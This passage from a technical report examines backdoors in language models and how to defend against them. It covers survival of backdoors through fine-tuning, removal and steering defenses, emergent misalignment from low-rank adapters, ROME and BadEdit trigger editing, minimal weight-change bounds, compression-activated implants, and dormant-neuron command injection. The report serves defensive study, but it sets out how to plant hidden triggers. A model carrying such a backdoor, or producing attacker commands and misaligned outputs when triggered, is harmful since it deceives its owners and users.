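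Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, listed from smallest to largest. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. None of the models sent credentials on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger.

A standard approximation helps to explain why some training erodes a backdoor and some does not. Let L(θ) be the backdoor's loss, a measure of how badly a model with weights θ performs the hidden behavior. If b is the gradient of that loss, g the gradient of the developer's ordinary loss and η the size of the training step, one ordinary step gives

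L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η(b · g)

When the two gradients point in unrelated directions, b · g is close to zero and the step barely affects the backdoor. When they oppose each other, the product is negative and the backdoor's loss rises. Knowing that the training has a harmless purpose is not enough to determine the sign of b · g. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they were initially strong and when their gradients conflicted less with those of ordinary training. They also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor before release so that much more of it survives.

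Reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen what remains of a backdoor, but the evidence is weak. In one test, where the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. Each test used 100 prompts, so chance could easily produce such a difference. The 30B model also solved only 6.7% of a standard set of software tasks with the backdoor, down from 33.7% before the tampering, so an owner who knew the original score would have noticed the drop.

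Even a 7% success rate can be enough for an attacker because, as Hu and colleagues explained, a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

### Disarming a trigger nobody knows

Developers can also try to find and remove the part of a model that produces the backdoor. This is easier if they know the trigger, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes, because they can then produce the bad behavior at will and look for its cause. Usually they do not know the trigger. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents a defense for models with unknown triggers and no clean copy to compare against. It is one of three new defenses that the Russian security site SecurityLab reported on in November 2026 (Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*).

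Li and Kim first worked out where backdoors are stored. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part moves information between words, and the MLP part transforms the information at each word. Li and Kim fine-tuned a backdoor into a 7B Llama model, then undid the weight changes in one part at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid every change to the attention parts, but it disappeared when they did the same to the MLP parts.

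The backdoor was also stored redundantly. It survived when the researchers undid the MLP changes in up to 11 consecutive blocks, and disappeared only at 12 or more. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six blocks were enough to remove it. The backdoor still worked after they shuffled the changes between blocks. This redundancy makes the backdoor hard to remove and suggests that fine-tuning changed much more than the backdoor required. The size of a fine-tuning update is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest update that could carry the same policy.

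Their defense resembles a vaccine. Starting from the suspicious model, they make several pairs of copies. One copy in each pair learns a new, known backdoor from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and the other trains on the clean data alone. Subtracting the weights of the second from those of the first leaves mainly the effect of the poison:

Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoored) − θᵢ(clean)

Each pair uses a different trigger and a different bad behavior, so parts of the model that change strongly in every pair probably help to link triggers to behaviors in general. Li and Kim suppress those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tune it lightly to restore its fluency. They report that this kept the models useful and removed backdoors that shifted the sentiment of answers, caused unjustified refusals or inserted malicious code.

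Other groups have found that removing one backdoor can weaken another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training a model to ignore one trigger also made it ignore others that were not included in the training. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender uses this effect by planting a backdoor with a known trigger, then training it away in the hope of also removing the attacker's unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% for a similar method. The approach depends on the two backdoors sharing internal mechanisms. In the *Dummy Backdoor* experiments, backdoors for the same task produced very similar internal changes, but the defense may fail if the attacker's backdoor does something the defender has not thought to imitate.

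Some methods instead delete particular directions from the weight change. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), five of six attacks on one model that describes images still succeeded more than 83% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the directions that the backdoor had taken over lowered the success rate to 0% in every setting. Antipov reports that a related method for language models lowered the rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining.

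*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that its method of deleting a direction did not distinguish useful directions from harmful ones. Applied to a clean adapter that made answers short, the method removed about 41% of the adapter's squared norm, and the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters. The paper recommends testing a model's behavior first and using the method only on suspicious models. But a developer who does not know the trigger may not see any suspicious behavior in those tests.

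Another defense in Antipov's report steers the backdoor into a separate block of the model during training, and the developer switches that block off before deployment. In most tests across four model families, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This can help a developer who controls the training run but whose data is poisoned, but not someone who downloads a model that already contains a backdoor.

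### Ghost Hunt

Activation steering might suppress a backdoor while the model runs, without changing its weights. It adds a fixed vector to the numbers that pass between layers, which pushes the model toward or away from some kind of behavior. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights.

More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names indicating that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and every one has different weights from the original. A user therefore expects the weights to have changed and cannot treat a difference as a sign of tampering.

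The researchers took their main steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking the models. A direction that can reveal whether a model is about to misbehave evidently does not necessarily control the misbehavior.

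A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. Steering also damaged the models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests could miss. Claims that a defense preserves a model's abilities should therefore be tested on the kind of output people will use.

In all these removal experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could present the trigger afterward and count how often it still worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure how much cleaning the model hurt its performance, but not whether the backdoor is gone.

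### How little trainable capacity is enough?

The backdoors in the Llama replication came from training all the weights. Many people now fine-tune with low-rank adapters instead, which restrict the shape of the update from the start. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + s × B × A

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training adjusts only B and A, so the update's rank cannot exceed r. The number of trainable weights is r × (m + n) instead of m × n. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, a rank-one adapter has 10,000 trainable weights and a rank-64 adapter has 640,000, compared with 25 million in the full matrix.

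An update's rank does not limit its norm. Multiplying every number in B by 100 also multiplies the update's norm by 100, but leaves its rank unchanged. A developer who accepts only low-rank updates therefore limits how many directions each matrix can change in, but not how far it can change in those directions.

Adapters are small files that people can share separately from the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them and that users often merge one into a model after only a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, so a backdoor does not require full-rank updates.

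A backdoor may need little capacity because it can redirect abilities the model already has. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that switch the language of a model's answers. The attention components that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language. The model could already write in both languages, so the backdoor only had to connect the trigger to that ability.

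Low-rank updates may make some sharp triggers harder to learn, but they do not reliably prevent them. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which studies image generators, points out that a backdoor must often produce completely different outputs for nearly identical prompts. A low-rank update tends to learn smooth, general changes, so plain fine-tuning on such conflicting examples was unstable and did not reliably produce the backdoor. However, the paper presents another way to put backdoors in adapters.

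### When narrow training spreads

Low-rank fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Some responses were misogynistic, and some expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

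This broad misalignment is not a backdoor, because it needs no trigger and ordinary questions reveal it, but it can become one. In an experiment that *Conditional misalignment* takes from Betley and colleagues, a model was trained on mostly benign data and a few examples, all in a particular format, in which it spoke as Adolf Hitler. The model behaved normally in most contexts but adopted the persona when the format appeared.

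Broad misalignment seems fairly easy to reverse when it doesn't depend on a trigger. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with 7 to 14 billion weights by training them on bad advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. They then trained the models on good answers from one topic and one type of task at a time. Most of these retrainings brought broad misalignment close to zero, even when the good answers came from a different type of task than the bad ones. By contrast, the backdoors in the Llama replication were hard to remove. But the test questions in the 2026 study were general, and *Conditional misalignment* suggests that countermeasures can suppress general misalignment while leaving misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

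Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how the effect depends on an adapter's rank by training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code of Betley and colleagues with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. At each rank, they collected 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. Another language model judged which answers were coherent and misaligned.

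| Rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell as rank rose. The prose column shows the same decline, which matters because these models sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, and that could hide misaligned prose. The models also became somewhat more likely to write insecure code, which they were trained to do, although that rate did not rise steadily.

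Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task precisely, so training instead uses a "misaligned persona" already in the model, which takes less capacity and also makes insecure code more likely. With more capacity, they suggest, training can build something specific to the task. As evidence, they report that rank-32 updates trained on insecure code lay along their persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They did not find the same concentration along a persona direction they had constructed independently, so this part of the explanation is less secure.

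The rank comparison uses one training run per rank. In a separate comparison at rank 32, the misalignment rate was 4.75% with one random seed and 0.12% with another, a gap about half as wide as the range in the table, so repeating the experiment could easily change the order of the intermediate ranks. The difference between ranks 1 and 64 is better supported because it also appeared at a higher learning rate. It did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

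The rank-64 adapters also always fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters, so rank was not the only difference between them. At a lower learning rate, the rank-one adapter learned nothing and showed no extra misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore interpret the result as a dose effect, in which rank and learning rate together determine how far the training goes. In their view, a rank-one adapter can be harmless because it has barely trained, or broadly misaligned because it has trained enough to learn the crude solution but not the precise one.

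Full fine-tuning on the insecure code produced almost no broad misalignment, 0.34% across four runs, compared with 3.41% for rank-32 adapters. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on the norm of the update, and concluded that the update's structure, rather than its norm, explained the difference. But high-rank updates can still cause misalignment. When they used harmful medical advice instead of code, full fine-tuning made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned.

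These results give little support for limiting rank as a safety rule. The insecure code produced the most broad misalignment at rank one, the strictest possible limit, while the medical advice produced plenty with no limit on rank. The study shows that an adapter confined to a single direction in each matrix can change a 32B model's behavior far outside its training task, but it did not test triggers, so it cannot show what rank a backdoor requires. A developer would have a fair chance of noticing broad misalignment in ordinary tests, but training on the insecure code with more capacity produced a narrower harm that fewer questions would reveal.

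## Rank-one edits and the smallest weight change that alters an output

Direct editing shows better than fine-tuning how small a weight change can be and still alter a model's behavior. An editor picks a new output for some input, calculates the weight change that would produce it, and applies that change to the model. A rank-one change to a single matrix is enough to replace one stored fact, while a backdoor that works in any sentence requires a somewhat larger change.

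### How a feed-forward layer stores associations

Most editing methods target feed-forward layers, the MLP parts in which Li and Kim found their backdoor. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that these layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Leaving out some constants, they write the layer as

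FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The vector x represents the text so far. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying x by it gives a score for how well the text matches that key. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each row of V is a value, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's score. A layer with 4,096 keys therefore works like 4,096 rules of the form "if the text matches this key, add this value to the output".

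Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model to check whether keys match recognizable text. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the first layer matched text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows.

The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of values most favored the token that actually followed the text that best matched their key. This is low, though far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Facts also do not each have their own rule. A typical input activates hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every individual value. Researchers still interpret the layer as keys and values, for example in *Transformer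 Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

A key that matches only one rare kind of text, paired with a value that pushes the model toward a particular answer, would already be a simple backdoor.

### How ROME rewrites one association

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the model's representation of the subject, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

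The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers contributed much more at that position than the attention layers.

ROME edits the second matrix of one such layer, the one that holds the values. It treats the whole vector of scores as a single key k, for which the matrix W returns the output Wk. To make the matrix return a new output v instead, it computes

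W′ = W + Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The terms do the following:

- k is the vector that the layer produces when the model reads the subject's name, averaged over many random contexts.
- v is an output that would make the model give the new answer. An optimizer searches for it, with a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the model's general idea of the subject intact.
- v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and the one the matrix gives now.
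- C is the sum of q × qᵀ over the keys q that ordinary text produces, which the researchers estimate from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse turns the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.
- The division scales the update so that W′k equals v exactly.

The update is one column times one row, so its rank is one. For any other key q, it shifts the output by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. If that number is close to zero, the output hardly changes. Likewise, the single-weight update to the toy classifier at the start of the report had no effect unless the fourth input was active.

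Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J. The first two results columns in the table give the share of cases in which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the original prompt and for reworded prompts. The last column gives the share of cases in which the old answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, where it is still correct.

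| Model and method | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
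| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Capping how much each weight could change made fine-tuning do less damage to the model's answers about similar subjects, but the new answer then often depended on the exact wording of the prompt. ROME had no cap and still did less damage, because it chose the direction of the change to limit the effect on other facts.

Editing "the Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer to a question that starts from Seattle. Changing that answer takes a second edit. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models to be more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models fine-tuned with a cap on weight changes. Researchers have since tried ROME on other kinds of content, including moral judgments in *CounterMoral* (2026).

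In the 2023 demonstration *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but ToxiGen is a benchmark about toxic language and could hardly have revealed a false claim about the Moon.

### From a false fact to a backdoor

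An edited fact makes a crude backdoor because anyone who asks about the topic triggers the false answer. An attacker would usually prefer a trigger that works on any input it is added to. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *BadEdit* that such a trigger is harder to edit in because it produces a different key in every sentence. They therefore insert several key-value pairs, derived from 15 examples with the trigger and the same 15 without it. The clean examples help to preserve normal performance.

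BadEdit changes one matrix in each of three neighboring layers. Those matrices hold 31 million weights in GPT-2 XL, about 2% of the total, and 200 million in GPT-J, about 3%. The edit covers many weights, but the change to each matrix has very low rank. The formula builds that change from at most 30 key-value pairs, one per example, so its rank cannot exceed 30. The edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and just over six on GPT-J.

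Li and colleagues planted backdoors for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, completing factual statements, and giving an opinion on a topic. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data and tested the backdoors again. The clean data was the task's full training set for the first two tasks and a general instruction dataset for the other two. The table gives attack success rates.

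| Task | GPT-2 XL, after the edit | GPT-2 XL, after clean tuning | GPT-J, after the edit | GPT-J, after clean tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| News topics | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Factual statements | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Opinions on a topic | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

These backdoors survived clean training much better than those in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, where success rates fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. But the two experiments differ too much to show that edited backdoors are generally more durable. Li and colleagues chose triggers that almost never occur in ordinary text, which they expected to protect the backdoors from clean tuning. Most of their backdoors also had to produce only a label or a short answer, while the coding agents had to carry out an action in the middle of a long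 task.

The side effects were small. On reading-comprehension questions unrelated to the backdoor, GPT-2 XL's share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.5% to 44.3%, and GPT-J's from 55.6% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the same 15 samples instead cut its score to 33.4% and gave a backdoor success rate of only 73.7% on film reviews.

The edit also barely changed clean accuracy on the film reviews. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL judged 57.8% of reviews correctly both before and after the edit, but this means little because it is not much better than guessing between two labels. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored 86.1% both times, which is better evidence that the edit left the ability intact.

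Li and colleagues also tried fewer samples. About 10 were enough for film reviews and about 15 for factual statements. These are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of documents in the pretraining experiments, but an attacker who edits a model needs its weights and a way to get people to use the altered copy.

### What later editing work added

In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) altered longer answers instead of labels. They edited chat models with 7 billion weights in less than 500 seconds, using fewer than 30 samples. When the trigger was present, the model still did the requested task, such as summarizing an article, but worked harmful content into its answer.

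To score the answers, they searched each one for keywords, had GPT-4 look for the intended content in answers without the keywords, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. A success therefore means that the intended content appeared somewhere in the answer, in any wording, not that the attacker could dictate a long text.

This is a natural weakness of the method because the edit sets the layer's output where the trigger occurs, while everything the model writes afterward also depends on the rest of its weights and the text it has already produced. In BadEdit, too, the opinion task had the lowest success rate for both models, before and after clean tuning. An attack that needs an exact command, like the one Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data, is a stricter test than any of these.

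An attacker can also implant a backdoor without changing any existing weight. In *Backdoor in Seconds*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) added a small lookup table to image models. The table compares parts of the incoming image with stored keys and, when it finds a match, replaces the model's internal representation of the image with that of a different image. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images in their main tests, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Because ΔW is zero in this attack, a limit on update size also needs a check that the model's structure is unchanged.

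### The smallest change to one layer

ROME gives one update that works, though not necessarily the smallest. Evans and Tanner derive the smallest for a single layer. Put the layer's inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix R, and the desired changes in its outputs as the columns of a matrix D. The update of smallest norm that produces those changes is

ΔW = D × R⁺

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. With one input r and one desired shift d, this becomes

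ΔW = d × rᵀ / ‖r‖², with norm ‖d‖ / ‖r‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. No smaller update can work, because a matrix of norm N can stretch a vector by a factor of at most N, and the update has to turn a vector of length ‖r‖ into one of length ‖d‖.

If the layer's input has norm 50 and its output must shift by a vector of norm 5, the smallest weight update that does this has norm 5/50 = 0.1. If the layer's weight matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and its entries have mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, its norm is about 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.9. The update's norm is about 0.12% of that.

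The necessary shift d depends on the layers that follow. To calculate it exactly, Evans and Tanner assume they can run those layers backward, at least near the current output, to find the intermediate vector that would produce the new answer. They tested the formula on a small five-layer classifier by training one layer at a time to change a single prediction while keeping the update small. Every successful update was larger than the predicted minimum, some only slightly. In the fourth layer, for example, the minimum was 0.104 and an update of 0.110 was enough.

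The rank of the smallest update cannot exceed the number of inputs whose outputs it alters. If the editor wants new outputs for three inputs and unchanged outputs for a thousand others, only three columns of D are nonzero, so D has rank at most three. Multiplying D by R⁺ cannot raise the rank. A backdoor that had to work on only one exact input would therefore need only a rank-one change, however many other outputs the attacker wanted to preserve.

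Letting an attacker change several layers instead of one can reduce the minimum total norm further, and never increases it, because the attacker can still choose to change just one. Evans and Tanner found that, in a ten-layer network without nonlinear functions, training produced smaller updates when it could change more layers. A change of 0.1 is enough in the example, but a smaller one might also be, so a defender cannot assume that changes below 0.1 are safe.

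### What it costs to leave other outputs alone

The update of norm 0.1 also shifts the output for every other input whose dot product with r is nonzero, and two inputs to the same layer usually have a large dot product. To preserve the outputs for a set of other inputs exactly, the editor can use only the component of r that is orthogonal to all of them. If that component has length p, the smallest update has norm ‖d‖/p.

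In the example, suppose that only 5 of the 50 units of length lie in a direction perpendicular to all the preserved inputs. The smallest update then has norm 5/5 = 1, which is ten times the earlier value and about 1.2% of the matrix. If r is entirely a combination of preserved inputs, p is zero and no update to this layer can meet all the requirements exactly. Evans and Tanner state the condition for an exact update in terms of R and D. When it fails, their formula gives the closest compromise, which misses some of the requested outputs.

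ROME uses the matrix C to penalize changes more heavily along directions that ordinary text uses often, but it doesn't require any particular output to be preserved. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and ordinary text varies ten times as much along the first as along the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Suppose also that the key to edit is (1, 1) and the necessary shift has norm 1.

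| Update | Norm | Shift caused in the output for an ordinary input (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 0.71 | 5 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.10 |

ROME's update is 40% larger than the smallest edit that alters the output, but it changes the model's output on the ordinary input about fifty times less. This makes it harder to notice and therefore more dangerous. A defender who ranked the two edits by norm would also rate ROME's as more dangerous, but the danger has little to do with the edit's size.

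An attacker does best with a trigger that produces a long internal vector in a direction that is rare for ordinary text, because this keeps p large. This may be one reason very rare words work well as triggers in editing attacks.

### A lower bound for any change

The exact formula covers one layer at a time. For changes anywhere in the network, Evans and Tanner prove a lower bound that depends on two quantities. The margin γ is the lead of the correct class's score over the runner-up's. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the vector of scores can move per unit of change in the weights, for a given input. An update Δθ can change the predicted class only if

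‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 × L)

The score vector can move a distance of at most L × ‖Δθ‖. Lowering the leading score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts closes the gap most efficiently, by √2 times the distance the vector moves.

The two results agree where both apply. If the layer in the running example is the network's last, L is the norm of its input, 50. A shift of norm 5 can close a margin of 7.07 by lowering one score by 3.54 and raising another by 3.54. The bound gives 7.07 / (√2 × 50) = 0.1, the same as the exact formula.

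In deeper networks the bound is usually loose. For one image in ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated Lipschitz constant was about 564. The bound then implies that no weight change with a norm below about 0.0032 can alter the prediction. Evans and Tanner pruned this network, setting its smallest weights to zero. The prediction changed only when the norm of the weight change reached 0.0914, nearly 30 times the bound. But pruning doesn't aim at a particular output, so an attacker who chose the direction of the change might need a much smaller one.

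### Backdoors that compression switches on

Evans and Tanner pruned that network to study an attack in which the model's owner makes the final change to the weights. Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run. They do this by pruning, by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or by low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest directions of a matrix. An attacker can train a model to behave normally, even when the trigger is present, until someone compresses it.

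Other researchers had already shown this for pruning and quantization. Evans and Tanner added low-rank approximation and extended the pruning attack to language models. The table gives some of their results before and after compression.

| Model and task | Compression | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 10 kinds of image | last layer cut from rank 10 to 8 | 10.1% → 96.2% | 85.9% → 85.1% |
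| ResNet18, 200 kinds of image | last layer cut from rank 200 to 190 | 0.7% → 99.4% | 58.3% → 57.2% |
| AlexNet, 10 kinds of image | 32 bits per weight cut to 8 | 14.8% → 91.8% | 83.5% → 82.2% |
| RoBERTa, answering questions | 5% of weights set to zero | 1.0% → 99.7% | 76.3% → 76.3% |
| Phi-2, answering questions | one matrix in every block cut from rank 2,560 to 2,000 | 14.0% → 99.5% | 87.5% → 55.0% |

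A success rate near 10% before compression matches that of a model that ignores the trigger, because there are 10 kinds of image and about a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. The attack was much less convincing on Phi-2, the largest model tested, because the backdoor was partly active before compression and accuracy fell enough afterward to alert any owner who ran an ordinary test.

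In one ten-class example of the low-rank version, the correct class led by a margin of 8.21 on a triggered image. Removing only the weakest of the last layer's ten directions reduced that margin by 16.74, which changed the prediction. The same removal reduced a clean image's margin by only 4.34, from 19.24. Training had arranged the weights so that the weakest directions suppressed the backdoor, and compression discards those directions first.

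The researchers made the implant by poisoning 20% of the training set and training the whole model on it, which is not a small change by most measures. The later compression step was the small change. A trusted person made it for an innocent purpose, and it contained nothing from the attacker. A per-update limit applied only to the compression step would miss the update that introduced the implant.

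An owner can use the lower bound to estimate how much compression is safe for a particular input. For the ResNet18 image with the margin of 2.55, the bound ruled out any change of class at 10% pruning, but not at 11%. The class changed at 17%. Evans and Tanner call this a provable threshold under their assumptions, but in practice it rests on an estimate of L, based on how the scores respond to tiny changes near the original weights. A larger change could take the network into a region where the scores respond more strongly.

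Based on the bound, compressing Phi-2 to about rank 2,100 should not alter its outputs on the validation samples. A less cautious estimate, based on the exact formula, lowered the limit to about 1,900, but Evans and Tanner describe that calculation as a sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate. In the experiment in the table, the backdoor was already almost fully active at rank 2,000, so a rank that seems safe on ordinary samples may not be safe on triggered ones.

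### A small cap on every weight

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) provided some of the earliest evidence about small weight changes in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* They limited the largest change to any single weight instead of the norm. They trained a backdoor into an already trained model and, after every step, clipped each weight to within a fixed distance of its original value.

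When each weight could change by at most 0.005, the backdoor worked on 90.6% to 99.9% of triggered images in three image classifiers, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The norm of the update was about 4% to 6% of the norm of the original weights. In small text classifiers, with a limit of 0.01 per weight, the backdoor worked 92% to 100% of the time, and the norm of the update was about 0.5% of the original norm in one type of network and 2.3% to 2.4% in the other.

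A tight enough cap stopped the attack. With a cap of 0.001, the text classifiers gave the attacker's answer on 52% to 59% of triggered inputs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a given cap was less effective in deeper networks. With a cap of 0.002, the attack succeeded 18% of the time in a network with 20 layers, 37% with 32 layers and 75% with 56.

This is partly because many small changes can add up to a large one. In the matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, moving every weight by 0.002 produces an update of norm 8.2, which is 82 times the 0.1 in the worked example. To keep the norm below 0.1, a cap on the change to each weight would have to be about 0.000024.

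Garg and colleagues assumed the attacker had the model's original training data, and their networks were tiny by current standards. They tested only one training method, so a backdoor might still fit within the tightest caps, where that method failed. An attacker can also concentrate the change in single neurons instead of spreading it over all the weights.

### Whether the guarantee covers an unknown trigger

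The lower bound applies to a single input. A developer with 10,000 test prompts can, in principle, calculate a safe update size for each one and accept only updates below the smallest. Those updates would leave all 10,000 answers unchanged. They could still change the output on the trigger, which is almost certainly not among the prompts and could have a completely different margin and Lipschitz constant.

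Extending the guarantee to all inputs makes it useless. An image exactly on the boundary between two of a classifier's classes has a margin of zero, so an arbitrarily small update can change the answer. The safe update size for all possible images is therefore zero. A language model accepts a finite number of prompts of a given length, but far too many to check. Methods that certify whole regions of weights have the same problem if they start from a list of inputs.

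Not every tiny update is dangerous. Changing the class of a borderline image is rarely useful, and an attacker needs a trigger that reliably produces a particular harmful output. That takes a larger weight change than altering the output for one fixed input. BadEdit needed several key-value pairs because the trigger's representation varied with its context, and the capped backdoors of Garg and colleagues, which had to work across a whole test set, changed the norm of the image classifiers' weights by several percent. A strict limit on the norm might block backdoors like these, but the theory doesn't guarantee this, because its minimum applies to a listed set of inputs and the attacker chooses the list.

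A limit that strict would also block useful edits. ROME uses the same formula whether the new value v encodes a correction or a falsehood, and the two edits can have the same norm and rank.

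## Edits to a few neurons, weights or bits

BadEdit and MEGen planted labels, short answers and loosely worded content, but an attacker who wants to take over a computer needs the model to write an exact command. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft got a model to do this by rewriting as few as six neurons. Their method, Lazarus, repurposes neurons that were doing almost nothing.

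### What a dormant neuron is

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one of the key-value pairs described earlier, and its activation is the number that multiplies its value vector. In most current models the activation is the product of two scores, one of which first passes through a function that works as a gate:

silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 10 comes out as almost exactly 10, but a score of −10 comes out as about −0.0005, so a strongly negative score practically switches the neuron off.

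A neuron is dormant if switching it off completely would hardly change the model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues measure that change as the average KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the neuron is switched off. They worked with the last feed-forward layer of each model, which has more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B. In that model, which NVIDIA made for command-line work, and in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, they could switch off 128 well-chosen neurons at once and keep the average below 0.001 nats. An attacker can therefore reuse many neurons without the owner noticing the loss of their original function.

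### Why one neuron per token can be enough

The last feed-forward layer comes just before the model scores every token in its vocabulary, so a vector added there acts almost directly on those scores. Suppose the highest-scoring next token has a score of 12 and the attacker's token has a score of 3. A neuron that adds 15 to the attacker's token raises its score to 18, which puts it first. If the neuron's gate score is 10 when the trigger is present and −10 otherwise, it shifts the token's score by less than 0.001 on benign inputs.

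The second token of the command needs a push in a different direction, so it gets its own neuron. By then the model is also reading the first token, which changes the layer's input. The second neuron can respond to that changed input, the third to the input after the second token, and so on until the command is complete.

Each neuron has three weight vectors, two for its scores and one for its output. If the model's internal vectors have 4,096 entries, a common length for models with 8 billion weights, seven neurons contain 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights, or about 0.001% of the model. The edit replaces seven rows or columns in each of three matrices, so its rank in each matrix is at most seven.

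### What the theorem guarantees

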